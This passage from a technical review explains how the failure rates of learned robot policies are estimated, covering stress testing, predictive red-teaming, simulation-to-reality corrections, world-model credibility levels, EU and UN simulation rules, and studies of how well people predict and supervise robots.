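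The search chose disturbances to cause failures, so the 18% of encounters in which it succeeded is not the system's failure rate. The other 82 encounters can't be counted as safe, because the search may have missed a way to make them fail. Adaptive stress testing gives engineers an example to investigate, provided that the simulated failure could also happen in reality. Engineers need random runs or importance sampling to estimate how often such failures occur.

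The distinction also matters when engineers fix the failures they find. Ten discovered failures might account for nearly all of a robot's risk or hardly any of it. A robot that passes all ten cases after retraining has improved on those cases, but its overall failure rate remains unknown. Some scoring systems also obscure the risk by combining severity with frequency. Kolhar describes a common one that multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) can score the same as a trivial failure that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10).

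### Predictive red-teaming

Stress testing needs a simulator, which can take months to build for a camera-driven robot. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to predict which changes in a robot's surroundings will make it fail, without simulating the task or testing the robot under those changes. They start with camera images from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image generator makes four edited versions of each image to show a change, such as blue lighting or a person beside the table. A vision-language model selects the version that best matches the editing instruction, or discards all four if none matches.

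The robot's policy then processes the edited images. The method measures how far the policy's internal values are from those for ordinary images, much as some runtime failure detectors do, and flags an image if the distance exceeds a threshold. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the robot's failure rate under ordinary conditions. Their policies succeeded about 65% of the time, so about 35% of ordinary images are flagged. If the method flags 80% of the images edited to show blue light, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

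Physical trials tested the predictions for two grasping policies under 12 changed conditions, with at least 20 trials of each policy in each condition. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points, even if the predictions were perfect. The first policy's predictions were almost as accurate as the experiment could detect, but the second policy's errors are too large for chance to explain.

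Some results would have surprised an engineer relying on intuition. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that height would matter much more. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

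This kind of prediction helps engineers find a robot's limits, but it is far too coarse to estimate a failure rate of one in 1,000. It also misses anything the camera can't see, such as a cup that is heavier than it looks. Because it uses only the first image of a run, it may miss later problems, such as a resident who moves halfway through the hand-over.

### When tests differ from use

Confidence intervals and the rule of three assume that engineers draw test conditions at random from the conditions of use, and that one run doesn't affect another. Importance sampling lets engineers draw test conditions from a different distribution, but they must know how it differs from the conditions of use. Vincent and colleagues state both assumptions, but a success rate in a demonstration or sales brochure rarely comes with such a statement.

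A small change in conditions can make an interval useless. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy for wiping up a spill, first with a white towel and a short blue mug like those in its training data, and then with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. The success rate was 80% in 50 familiar trials and 28% in 50 unfamiliar ones. An interval calculated correctly from the familiar trials alone would have been 66–90%, far above the success rate with the new towel and mug.

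Repeating trials under the same conditions can also add little information. In the towel-folding comparison, each policy was tried ten times from each of five starting arrangements, for 50 trials in total. If the arrangement largely determines whether the robot succeeds, those 50 trials reveal little more about new arrangements than five would. Repetition still helps measure the robot's consistency, but a care home needs trials with many different residents, cups and chairs.

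If engineers record the conditions of each trial, they can weight the trials, as in importance sampling, to adjust the result for a home with a different mix of conditions. Weighting can't account for a condition that never appeared in the trials, so Vincent and colleagues extend their bounds to allow for a stated amount of difference between testing and use.

Suppose a robot hands over 3,000 cups of tea in a laboratory without a spill. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the spill rate. But if up to 5% of hand-overs in a care home involve conditions that the tests left out, the robot might spill the tea in all of them, and the limit rises to about 5.1%. Another 3,000 perfect hand-overs in the same laboratory would lower it only to about 5.05%. Engineers would learn more from a few hundred hand-overs in care homes, which could include some of the conditions missing from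 the laboratory.

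## How simulation results are linked to real-world results

A simulator can put a tea robot through thousands of hand-overs in a night, including ones with glare, reclining residents and unfamiliar cups, without risk of scalding anyone. These runs are evidence about how the robot would perform in a care home only if the simulated robot succeeds and fails in roughly the same situations as the real one. Engineers check this with paired trials, in which they run the same situation once in reality and once in simulation and compare the outcomes. They can also use the pairs to correct for the simulator's errors. By combining a few dozen physical trials with thousands of simulated ones, they can then predict the robot's average failure rate more precisely than they could from the physical trials alone.

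### Where the simulation gap comes from

The simulation gap is the difference between how a policy performs in a simulator and how it performs in reality. Much of it comes from contact. A physics simulator can calculate an arm's movement through empty air quite accurately, but whether a wet cup slips depends on friction, which engineers seldom know exactly. Appearance also contributes, because a rendered table never has quite the right light or texture. Badithela and colleagues note that current policies can be sensitive to both kinds of mismatch. Sensors add further errors, because a simulator reproduces a real camera's blur, lag and washout in sunlight only if somebody has modelled them.

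People's reactions are harder still to simulate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a simpler driving simulation, in which other road users follow a fixed path whatever the car does, with one in which they react to the car. It measured how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. The correlation between the two simulations was only about 0.43, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A simulated resident who never pulls her hand away would probably be an equally poor guide to near misses with a robot.

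Simulated and real results would differ somewhat even with a perfect simulator, because many policies start each movement from random noise and a real trial repeated from the same position can end differently. Badithela's team reduced this difference by using the same random numbers in simulated and real trials. For each physical starting position, they also ran 20 simulated trials, shifting the object within a two-centimetre square, and averaged the scores.

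To build their simulator, the team scanned the room, measured the camera positions, made 3D models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph, and adjusted the lighting until the policy did as well as possible in simulation. Adjusting the lighting this way could easily inflate the simulated success rate, so the raw rate alone is not a reliable estimate of real-world success.

### Ranking policies, estimating rates and replacing tests

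How much the gap between simulated and real results matters depends on what the simulator is used for. A developer choosing between policies only needs it to rank them correctly. A care home deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know the actual success rate. An engineer who wants to skip a particular physical test needs the simulator to predict the result of that test accurately.

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are badly wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real hand-overs, and in 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated rates is 1, and a developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score gets the best one. But a care home that requires 75% success would accept the middle policy because it scored 80% in simulation, and that policy would fail in 40% of real hand-overs.

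Similar success rates in simulation and reality don't show that a simulator can replace individual tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (a different paper from the one on sequential comparison, with the same main title) describes MetaFine, a test framework for delicate grasping, and reports 60 paired trials of one policy. The robot succeeded 41 times in reality and 36 times in simulation. The outcomes differed in 19 pairs, with 12 successes only in reality and seven only in simulation, so predictions of individual grasps based on the simulator would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

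### Studies that compare simulated and real outcomes

The best-known early evidence came from SIMPLER, a simulated test suite from 2024. Its developers adjusted the simulator's physics to match recorded motion and edited its images to resemble the real scene. According to Badithela and colleagues, SIMPLER ranked vision-language-action models in the same order as physical tests did. Later studies have found similar agreement between simulated and physical results, both across policies and for one policy under different conditions.

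Agreement between simulated and real-world rankings is weaker evidence when fewer policies are compared. A random ranking would be correct one time in six for three policies, and one time in 24 for four. The correlation also tends to be high when the policies differ a lot in performance, since almost any simulator will score a good policy above a very poor one. A high correlation across such a wide range is little evidence that the simulator can separate two nearly equal policies, which is what developers usually need.

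Since 2025, more of these studies have used world models, learned simulators that generate what a robot's cameras would see after each action. An engineer can set one up from a photograph or a written description, without modelling every object. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) cites WorldGym, a 2025 project that found policy rankings inside a world model can correlate with real outcomes. But it also cites Target-Bench, a path-planning test for legged robots, on which the best video models scored only 0.341 out of 1 even though their footage looked convincing.

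Oefinger's team compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 driving clips, each with a commanded manoeuvre such as a turn, and used a separate network to identify the manoeuvre in each generated video. On real clips, that network estimated the car's path with an average error of 0.77 metres.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is more realistic) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
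| The same, with more weight on motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Commanded manoeuvres that the video showed | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Runs that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average path error under 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos look more realistic than Epona's, but Epona follows commands much better. Both models produced the commanded manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing, so they respond to the car's actions. Epona still showed the wrong manoeuvre almost half the time. If a policy steers left and the world model shows the car going straight on into a lorry, the crash results from an error in the world model, not in the policy. Two models are too few to establish how often realism and command-following diverge, but the comparison shows that a developer can't use one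 as a measure of the other.

A world model learns from recordings of what people or earlier robots did, but a new policy may do things that nobody recorded. If no demonstrator ever tilted a full cup, the model has no examples of tea running over the rim and might show the tea staying in the cup. Careful demonstrations include few such failures, so a model trained on them is least reliable at predicting the events a safety engineer most needs to foresee.

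### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, accepts that the simulator is wrong and measures by how much. It applies a general statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. Let Y be the robot's real score in some situation and f its simulated score in the same situation. Averaged over all situations,

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f].

The first term on the right is the simulator's average, which engineers can easily measure with many runs. The second is the average gap, which they estimate from paired trials.

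Suppose the tea robot succeeds in 80% of thousands of simulated hand-overs. In 50 paired trials it succeeds in 60% of the real ones and 76% of the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is

80% + (60% − 76%) = 64%.

The corrected result is higher than the 60% measured in reality because the simulator also did worse than usual on those 50 hand-overs. They were probably slightly harder than average, which would make the real score on them a little low. The correction is right on average, however poor the simulator is, provided that engineers draw the paired situations at random from the same mix as the rest.

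A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. With enough simulated runs to make their average practically exact, the typical error is √(Var(Y − f)/n), where Y is the real outcome, f is the simulated outcome and n is the number of pairs. When each run either succeeds or fails, Var(Y − f) is the share of pairs with different outcomes minus the square of the gap between the two success rates. The 50 real trials alone would have a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. The simulator succeeded in eight more of the 50 pairs than the robot did, so at least eight outcomes must differ. If exactly eight differ, the error falls to 5.2 points. If 20 differ, it rises to 8.7 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone. The estimate is 64% in both cases, so the engineer needs the pair-by-pair record to tell whether the simulation helped.

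The team tested SureSim with a robot arm that moved toy kitchen objects. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and was then tested on other objects. Scores recorded partial progress, such as a grasp followed by a failed release. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Intervals narrow slowly as trials are added, so by the team's measure this reduction saved over 25% of the trials that physical testing alone would have needed for the same precision.

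For π₀, a vision-language-action model trained further on seven of the objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. About 500 additional simulations gave nearly all of the benefit, because the remaining error came from the 60 pairs.

In another test of π₀, the correlation between simulated and real results depended on a single starting position. The team had placed objects at four positions, one of which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. When they left that position out, the correlation dropped from 0.59 to about −0.05, although the robot, policy and simulator were the same. The simulator evidently reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but it did not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones.

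One weakness of SureSim is that its guarantee depends on the additional simulated cases coming from the same mix as the real ones. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the team took more than 2,100 models from a public library and removed those with no real counterpart. The simulated and real mixes are similar, but nobody can show that they are the same.

### How much correlation is worth

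SureSim gives the simulator full weight. Luo and colleagues' method, Sim2Val, adjusts the weight to how useful the simulator proves to be, using an older technique called control variates. With real scores F, simulated scores G, n pairs and k additional simulated runs, the estimate is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G over the additional runs.

Setting β to 1 gives nearly the same calculation as SureSim, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With β at 0.5, the estimate for the tea robot would be 60% + 0.5 × (80% − 76%) = 62%.

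The best β is the one that gives the lowest variance, the square of the typical error. Because the pairs and the additional runs are independent, their variances add:

Variance = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]/n + β² Var(G)/k.

Here Cov(F, G), the covariance, measures how far real and simulated scores rise and fall together. This expression is lowest when β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Substituting that value gives

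Variance = Var(F)/n × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. The factor before the bracket is the variance from real trials alone, so the bracket shows what simulation contributes.

With 100 pairs and 9,900 additional simulated runs, k/(k + n) is 0.99. If the correlation is 0.9, the bracket is 1 − 0.99 × 0.81, or about 0.2, and the 100 pairs are equivalent to about 500 real trials. If the correlation is 0.3, the bracket is 0.91, and the pairs are equivalent to only about 110. Running a billion additional simulations instead of 9,900 would hardly change either figure, because the bracket cannot fall below 1 − ρ². Engineers with a weakly correlated simulator would therefore gain more from improving it or running more real trials than from running more simulations.

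MetaFine used prediction-powered inference to correct success rates from three sets of 20 paired trials. In one set, the correction raised one policy's physical success rate from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% found in a large physical test. Across the three sets, the spread of the estimates for that policy fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6, a cut in variance of about 95%. But the 60 outcomes described earlier have a correlation of only about 0.32, which, by the formula above, can cut variance by at most about 10%. Three estimates are too few to measure a spread reliably, so their close agreement was probably mostly luck.

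Luo's team got its best results on real driving, using a simulator that rebuilds a recorded drive from the car's own sensor data. They compared the simulated and real versions of 138 drives through intersections and 75 along curvy roads, measuring the closest distance to another vehicle and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. The correlations between simulated and real measurements exceeded 0.9, and adding several hundred simulated drives cut the variance by 70–83%. For the closest distance at intersections, the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives.

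These conditions favoured the simulator. It replayed past drives with the same driving policy as the real car, so the simulated car was unlikely to leave the recorded path. If a new policy turned where the old one went straight, the simulator would have to produce views that no camera had recorded.

Results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. The team commanded it to walk at various speeds and in various directions for two seconds and measured its error in following each command. Across 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, the correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by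 about 6% compared with using all 200 real runs alone. Luo and colleagues write that matching this result without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. When all 200 pairs are counted, the gain is worth about 12 extra real runs. Some of the gain may come from the command rather than the simulation, because some commands are harder to follow than others.

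Sim2Val's intervals also need careful interpretation. Badithela and colleagues tested a control-variates procedure developed for self-driving, using two versions of a simulator so they could calculate the true average. As they added simulated runs, the procedure's intervals contained the true average less often. Intervals from such methods can look precise because they understate the uncertainty, especially when there are few paired runs.

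### Averages and rare disasters

Both methods estimate averages, and neither can show that a disaster is rare. Suppose a robot scalds someone once in 10,000 hand-overs because a cup's handle breaks, and the simulator has no breakable handles. Fifty paired trials will almost certainly include no scald, in which case the real and simulated results agree on scalds, the correction is zero, and the estimated scald rate is also zero.

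If simulated and physical hand-overs have the same outcome in all 50 pairs tested, the outcomes could still differ in up to 6% of hand-overs, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Showing that they differ in fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 matching pairs, which is as many physical trials as it would take to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 without a simulator. Importance sampling can efficiently estimate a simulator's rate of rare failures, but a few dozen pairs can't establish that the robot fails at the same rate.

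Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only averages, and they leave measures of extreme harm to future work. They also warn that it assumes randomly drawn conditions, whereas test drivers often seek out interesting situations. For the tea robot, paired simulation can make an estimate of how often it completes a hand-over more precise, but evidence about scalds has to come from other sources, such as a lid or a proven limit on the cup's tilt.

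Simulation still helps engineers find dangers. If a simulated robot knocks over a cup, an engineer can set up the same situation with a real robot and a cup of cold water. A single failure confirmed this way is useful even if the simulator's results correlate poorly with real-world results. Thousands of simulated successes are much less useful without other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

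### Levels of trust for world models

Engineers can check a physics simulator's parts against measurements, for example by comparing its friction setting with the friction of a real table. A world model has no separate friction setting to check, so Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, L0 to L4, that it should pass in order before its results count as evidence about safety.

At L0, the video only has to be coherent, and its results don't support any claim about the policy. At L1, different actions must lead to different outcomes that match those actions. Vista and Epona both meet this requirement, but neither has yet been shown to produce physically correct outcomes.

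L2 requires the developer to state the conditions and the length of run for which the model's reactions match reality. The model must also reject anything outside those limits. The limits depend on the training data, so developers have to find them with statistical tests. In the team's measurements, Epona's path stayed accurate enough for 3.2 seconds. That might be long enough to judge an emergency stop, but not a journey across a busy junction. The team measured only this time limit, not L2's other requirements.

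L3 requires a way to tell whether the policy or the world model caused a failure. At L4, developers must show that success in the world model correlates with success in reality under the stated conditions. Oefinger and colleagues give WorldGym's comparison as their example of this kind of evidence.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that they are sufficient or in the right order. No existing detectors let a world model reject unfamiliar conditions across different kinds of robot, and the records of real failures needed for L3 are scarce. Meeting L4 also doesn't show that simulated success rates are accurate, because a correlation can be perfect while those rates are 10 to 30 points too high, as in the example of the three policies. Anyone who uses a simulator to estimate a success rate should also have to report its average error, which they can calculate from the same paired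 trials.

### What European and UN vehicle rules require

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have gone further in setting out what a manufacturer must show before it can use simulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) contains criteria for judging a "virtual toolchain", meaning all the simulation software behind a set of results. The manufacturer records its evidence in a simulation handbook, which the approval authority assesses.

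| Criterion | What the manufacturer has to document |
|---|---|
| Management | Each release of the simulator, and which release produced each result |
| Team | The training and competence of the people who check the simulator and use it |
| Data | The measurements used to calibrate and check it, and the functions they cover |
| Description | Its purpose, assumptions and limits, and why the remaining difference from reality is tolerable for the test |
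| Criticality | How badly people could be hurt if it were wrong, and how much its results influence the vehicle |
| Verification | That the code is sound and numerical errors are small, and which settings affect the results most |
| Validation | That it agrees with physical measurements, such as speeds or the moment of braking, within stated thresholds |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs, settings and structure could change the results |

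Simulation results are hard to interpret if the management criterion is not met. Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026) argue in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* that nobody can tell whether an effect came from the robot or the set-up without being able to reconstruct how the simulated test was configured. They extended a test framework to record automatically where each file came from, and tried it on a simulated wheeled robot. The European rules also require a simulator with random elements to be able to repeat a run exactly.

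Manufacturers have to add a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in simulation results. If a simulator gives a stopping distance of 20 metres and unknown tyre friction could add two, the manufacturer has to plan for 22. The rules also distinguish natural variation, which more research can't remove, from lack of knowledge, which it can.

The regulation sets no numerical standard for how closely a simulation must match reality. Manufacturers choose the measurements and thresholds and justify them for the purpose of the test. This is sensible for rules that must cover everything from a tyre model to a complete virtual city, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgment. The assessor has little power over one criterion, the expertise of the manufacturer's team, because the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment with its own. The authority may, however, run physical tests of the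 complete toolchain.

Under these rules, approval may not rest on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests relevant to the vehicle's operational domain, including keeping in lane and avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the vehicle's path. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made unlimited production of self-parking cars possible and added tests for them, but left the simulation criteria unchanged.

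The UN has taken a similar approach. According to UN News (2026), the automated-driving rules adopted in June 2026 require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed change to the global version of those rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex on simulation with almost the same title as the European one.

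World models do not fit these criteria well. The European text suggests checking the models of the surroundings, sensors and vehicle separately or in combination. A world model merges all three in one network, so only the combined check is possible. Checking its code would reveal little, for the same reason that reading a learned policy's code reveals little. A manufacturer could still meet the validation criterion with enough paired trials, but would have to make up for the missing evidence about the three individual models.

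### Whether credibility carries over to a new setting

A simulator that matches reality in one operational domain may not match it in another. In SureSim's results for π₀, leaving out just one starting position on the same table removed the correlation between simulated and real results. Moving to a different care home changes much more, including the light, the cups, the floor and the people.

Some parts of a simulator should carry over to new settings. An arm has the same motors in every home, so a well-tested model of its movement remains useful. More surprisingly, Luo and colleagues found that a network trained to relate the results of driving simulations that need little computation to those that need more still improved the correlation between them in a type of traffic situation it had not seen. Relationships learned in one setting can therefore help in another, although both settings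 here were simulated.

Under the European rules, manufacturers should choose enough test scenarios for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", but no finite set of scenarios can guarantee this. Under the levels that Oefinger and colleagues propose for world models, a simulator would instead give no results outside its tested conditions. This is safer but depends on detectors that may fail. The European rules come closer to this approach in their provision that the assessment should define the limits within which a manufacturer may use the tool.

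Reusing an old correction in a new place is especially risky because the result looks as if somebody has already checked it. Suppose the simulator still predicts 80% success in a second care home, but the true rate there is 50% because more residents recline. Applying the 16-point correction from the first home gives 64% again, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Fifty new paired trials would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

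A manufacturer can't run 50 pairs of simulated and real trials in each of a thousand homes, but it can run some in a few dozen homes chosen at random. The average gap between simulated and real results in those homes then estimates the average for the whole group. The differences between the sampled homes show how far a single home might depart from that average, which more runs of a simulator tuned to one building cannot show.

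## Studies of whether operators can predict a robot

A care worker may be unable to predict a robot arm's next movement or a particular failure, even when the arm's failure rate is well estimated. Researchers study this by asking people to predict what a robot will do and comparing their answers with what it does. So far, people have predicted failures only moderately well, and a software update can make what they have learned about the robot out of date.

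### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that predictability and legibility can conflict, although people often assume that a robot which moves as they expect also makes its intentions clear. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

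Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. A straight reach is predictable to someone who knows which cup is the goal, but an observer who doesn't know can't tell during the first half of the reach. If the hand swings wide to the right, the observer can tell early that it is heading for the right-hand cup, although someone who knew the goal would not have expected the detour.

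The mathematical model gives each path a cost, such as its length, and treats the cheapest path to the goal as the most predictable. For legibility, it assumes that the observer weighs the possible goals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal).

If a robot is equally likely to reach for either of two cups, and its movement so far is three times as likely for the right-hand cup as for the left, an observer should be 75% sure that it is reaching for the right-hand cup. A legible path raises the observer's confidence in the correct cup as early as possible.

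*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes the experiment, in which 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it, from 1 to 7. They rated the straight path 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they could tell the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct guesses, the legible path scored 6.75 and the straight one 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, since the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

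Participants found the swerving path at least as predictable as the straight one for HERB, the only real robot of the three. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. An engineer therefore can't assume that a care worker will find the same movements natural as she does.

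In a second experiment with the dot, exaggerating the swerve made the goal clearer up to a point, beyond which wider swerves didn't help. In a follow-up, people who saw the widest swerve were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

Legibility seems to matter more when people work with the robot than when they watch it on video. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork on a physical task than predictable motion did. A policy trained on demonstrations will probably move legibly only if the demonstrators did, and they usually concentrate on finishing the task.

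### Forecasting success and failure

A care worker who can predict which cup a robot arm will take may still not know whether the arm will drop it. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well non-experts forecast success, using recorded trials of three learned policies, including the vision-language-action model OpenVLA. They analysed responses from 101 people recruited online, who each considered 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Before each video, participants saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task. They then rated their confidence that the robot would succeed.

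Only the estimated success rate significantly improved participants' forecasts, which were then correct 61.9% of the time. Someone who forecast success every time would have been right more often, about 66% of the time, because that was the policies' average success rate and Sheidlower and colleagues chose successful and failed videos in proportion to each task's real success rate. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers inferred the forecasts from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a forecast of failure. But participants also seemed overconfident. When they gave the highest confidence rating, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%, so the robot would fail about one time in four.

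People may predict a deployed robot less accurately than they did in the study, because the study's "estimates" were real success rates from earlier trials. A robot facing a new task would have to estimate its own success rate.

Most participants also valued descriptions of likely failures, although these didn't improve their forecasts. Someone who knows that a robot tends to drop vases can still prepare to catch one without knowing which attempt will fail. When 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, some asked whether a failure would hurt anyone or damage the floor, which a success rate doesn't measure.

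Descriptions of a system's behavior may be more useful when they identify the kinds of cases it handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments on AI aids with 225 participants in three domains. Participants who were told how well the AI performed on particular groups of cases corrected more of its failures and relied on it more where it was accurate.

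### Critical states and lessons

Operators could also learn from examples of the robot's behaviour, but a random sample would show mostly uneventful moments. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people the moments when the policy's choice of action matters most. They call a state s critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

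where Q(s, a) is the total reward the policy expects after taking action a, and t is a chosen threshold. When a tea robot crosses an empty room, its best action might be worth 10 points and the average action 9.8. When it is about to let go of the cup, the best might still be worth 10 but the average only 2. With a threshold of 5, only the second moment is critical.

The team tested the idea on 60 people with two learned policies for a simple highway simulator. One policy crashed every 700 time steps on average, while the other crashed every 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw ten critical moments for each policy, ten random moments, or a minute of continuous driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical moments reported a significantly higher likelihood of taking control from the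 worse policy (p = 0.001). They also rated that policy as less trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who saw critical moments were also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. That is desirable with a good policy but could be dangerous with the worse one. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, by contrast, almost half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly at critical moments still mistakenly chose to take over at a similar moment.

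Lessons with exercises and feedback haven't yet solved the problem either. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes across small grids. One group predicted routes and received corrections, a second also explained its predictions, and a third corrected wrong routes and explained the errors. The groups did not differ significantly in a test right after the lessons, or in a second test a day or so later, which 30 people took. Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting may help people remember, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Each group had only 12 to 14 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

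The choice of robot affected participants' predictions more than the teaching method did. Participants predicted a delivery robot that avoided mud much better than one that could make a detour to pick up a skateboard, because the skateboard robot's options were more nearly equal under its rule. Even the skateboard robot had a grid of only 30 squares and a rule with a few terms, whereas a vision-language-action model has no such rule to teach.

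### Taking over from automation

A supervisor also has to notice a failure in time and respond well. Most of the evidence on this comes from conditionally automated cars, in which the driver may do something else but must take over when the system reaches its limits. Researchers call a driver's trust calibrated if it matches the system's reliability, so that she relies on the system where it works and watches it closely where it may fail.

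*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a driving-simulator study in which people trusted the automation less, monitored it more and took over more often when driving was riskier. Their trust fell after an automation failure, then fully recovered. They monitored the automation more when the failure began, but less as soon as it ended. If the cause of the failure is still present, drivers who have regained their trust and reduced their monitoring are poorly prepared for the next failure.

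Obvious failures are easier to respond to than silent ones. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) exposed 38 people in a simulator to a ransomware message on the car's screen and to a silent failure in which the displays stopped showing turn signals. Drivers took over more often after the ransomware message. After both failures, they steered less steadily than the automation had, so taking over also carried a risk.

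An automatic alarm can alert people to a failure they would otherwise miss, but they may stop responding to the alarm if it is unreliable. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* compared in-car assistants whose information was correct 67% or 100% of the time. When the assistant gave information only when asked, drivers obeyed fewer requests to take over from the less reliable assistant. Their answers to questions about trust did not change, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

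Drivers can also come to rely on automation quickly. *Do you trust me?* describes tests in which a hidden human driver simulated the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. Not intervening may have been the right decision, but it would be dangerous if the automation had swerved by mistake.

### Why a better robot can make a worse team

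With experience, operators form a mental model of when a machine succeeds and when it errs. An update can reduce total errors but cause new ones in situations where operators have learned to relax. For example, a tea robot might stop spilling tea on reclining residents but start dropping glasses. A care worker who still watches the robot only when it serves reclining residents will miss the new failures.

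*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers inspected 150 objects with an AI's help. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they had the object checked without the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

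A worker who knows exactly where the old AI errs accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations and earns $3.20. If all 15 of the updated AI's errors fall among the objects she trusts and she doesn't change her habits, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. In the experiment, teams whose update introduced new errors did worse than teams that kept the less accurate AI, while teams whose update only removed errors did better.

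Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the worst case above, it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. Compatibility can be much lower after ordinary retraining. When they retrained a model for predicting hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved, but it kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

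Operators may not notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people identify faces in old photographs while the software sometimes switched between two recognition models. In 48.87% of comparisons, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of comparisons where the model had changed and 62% where it had not, even though the older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one only 20. Changes in a robot's movement might be easier to see, but this study doesn't test that.

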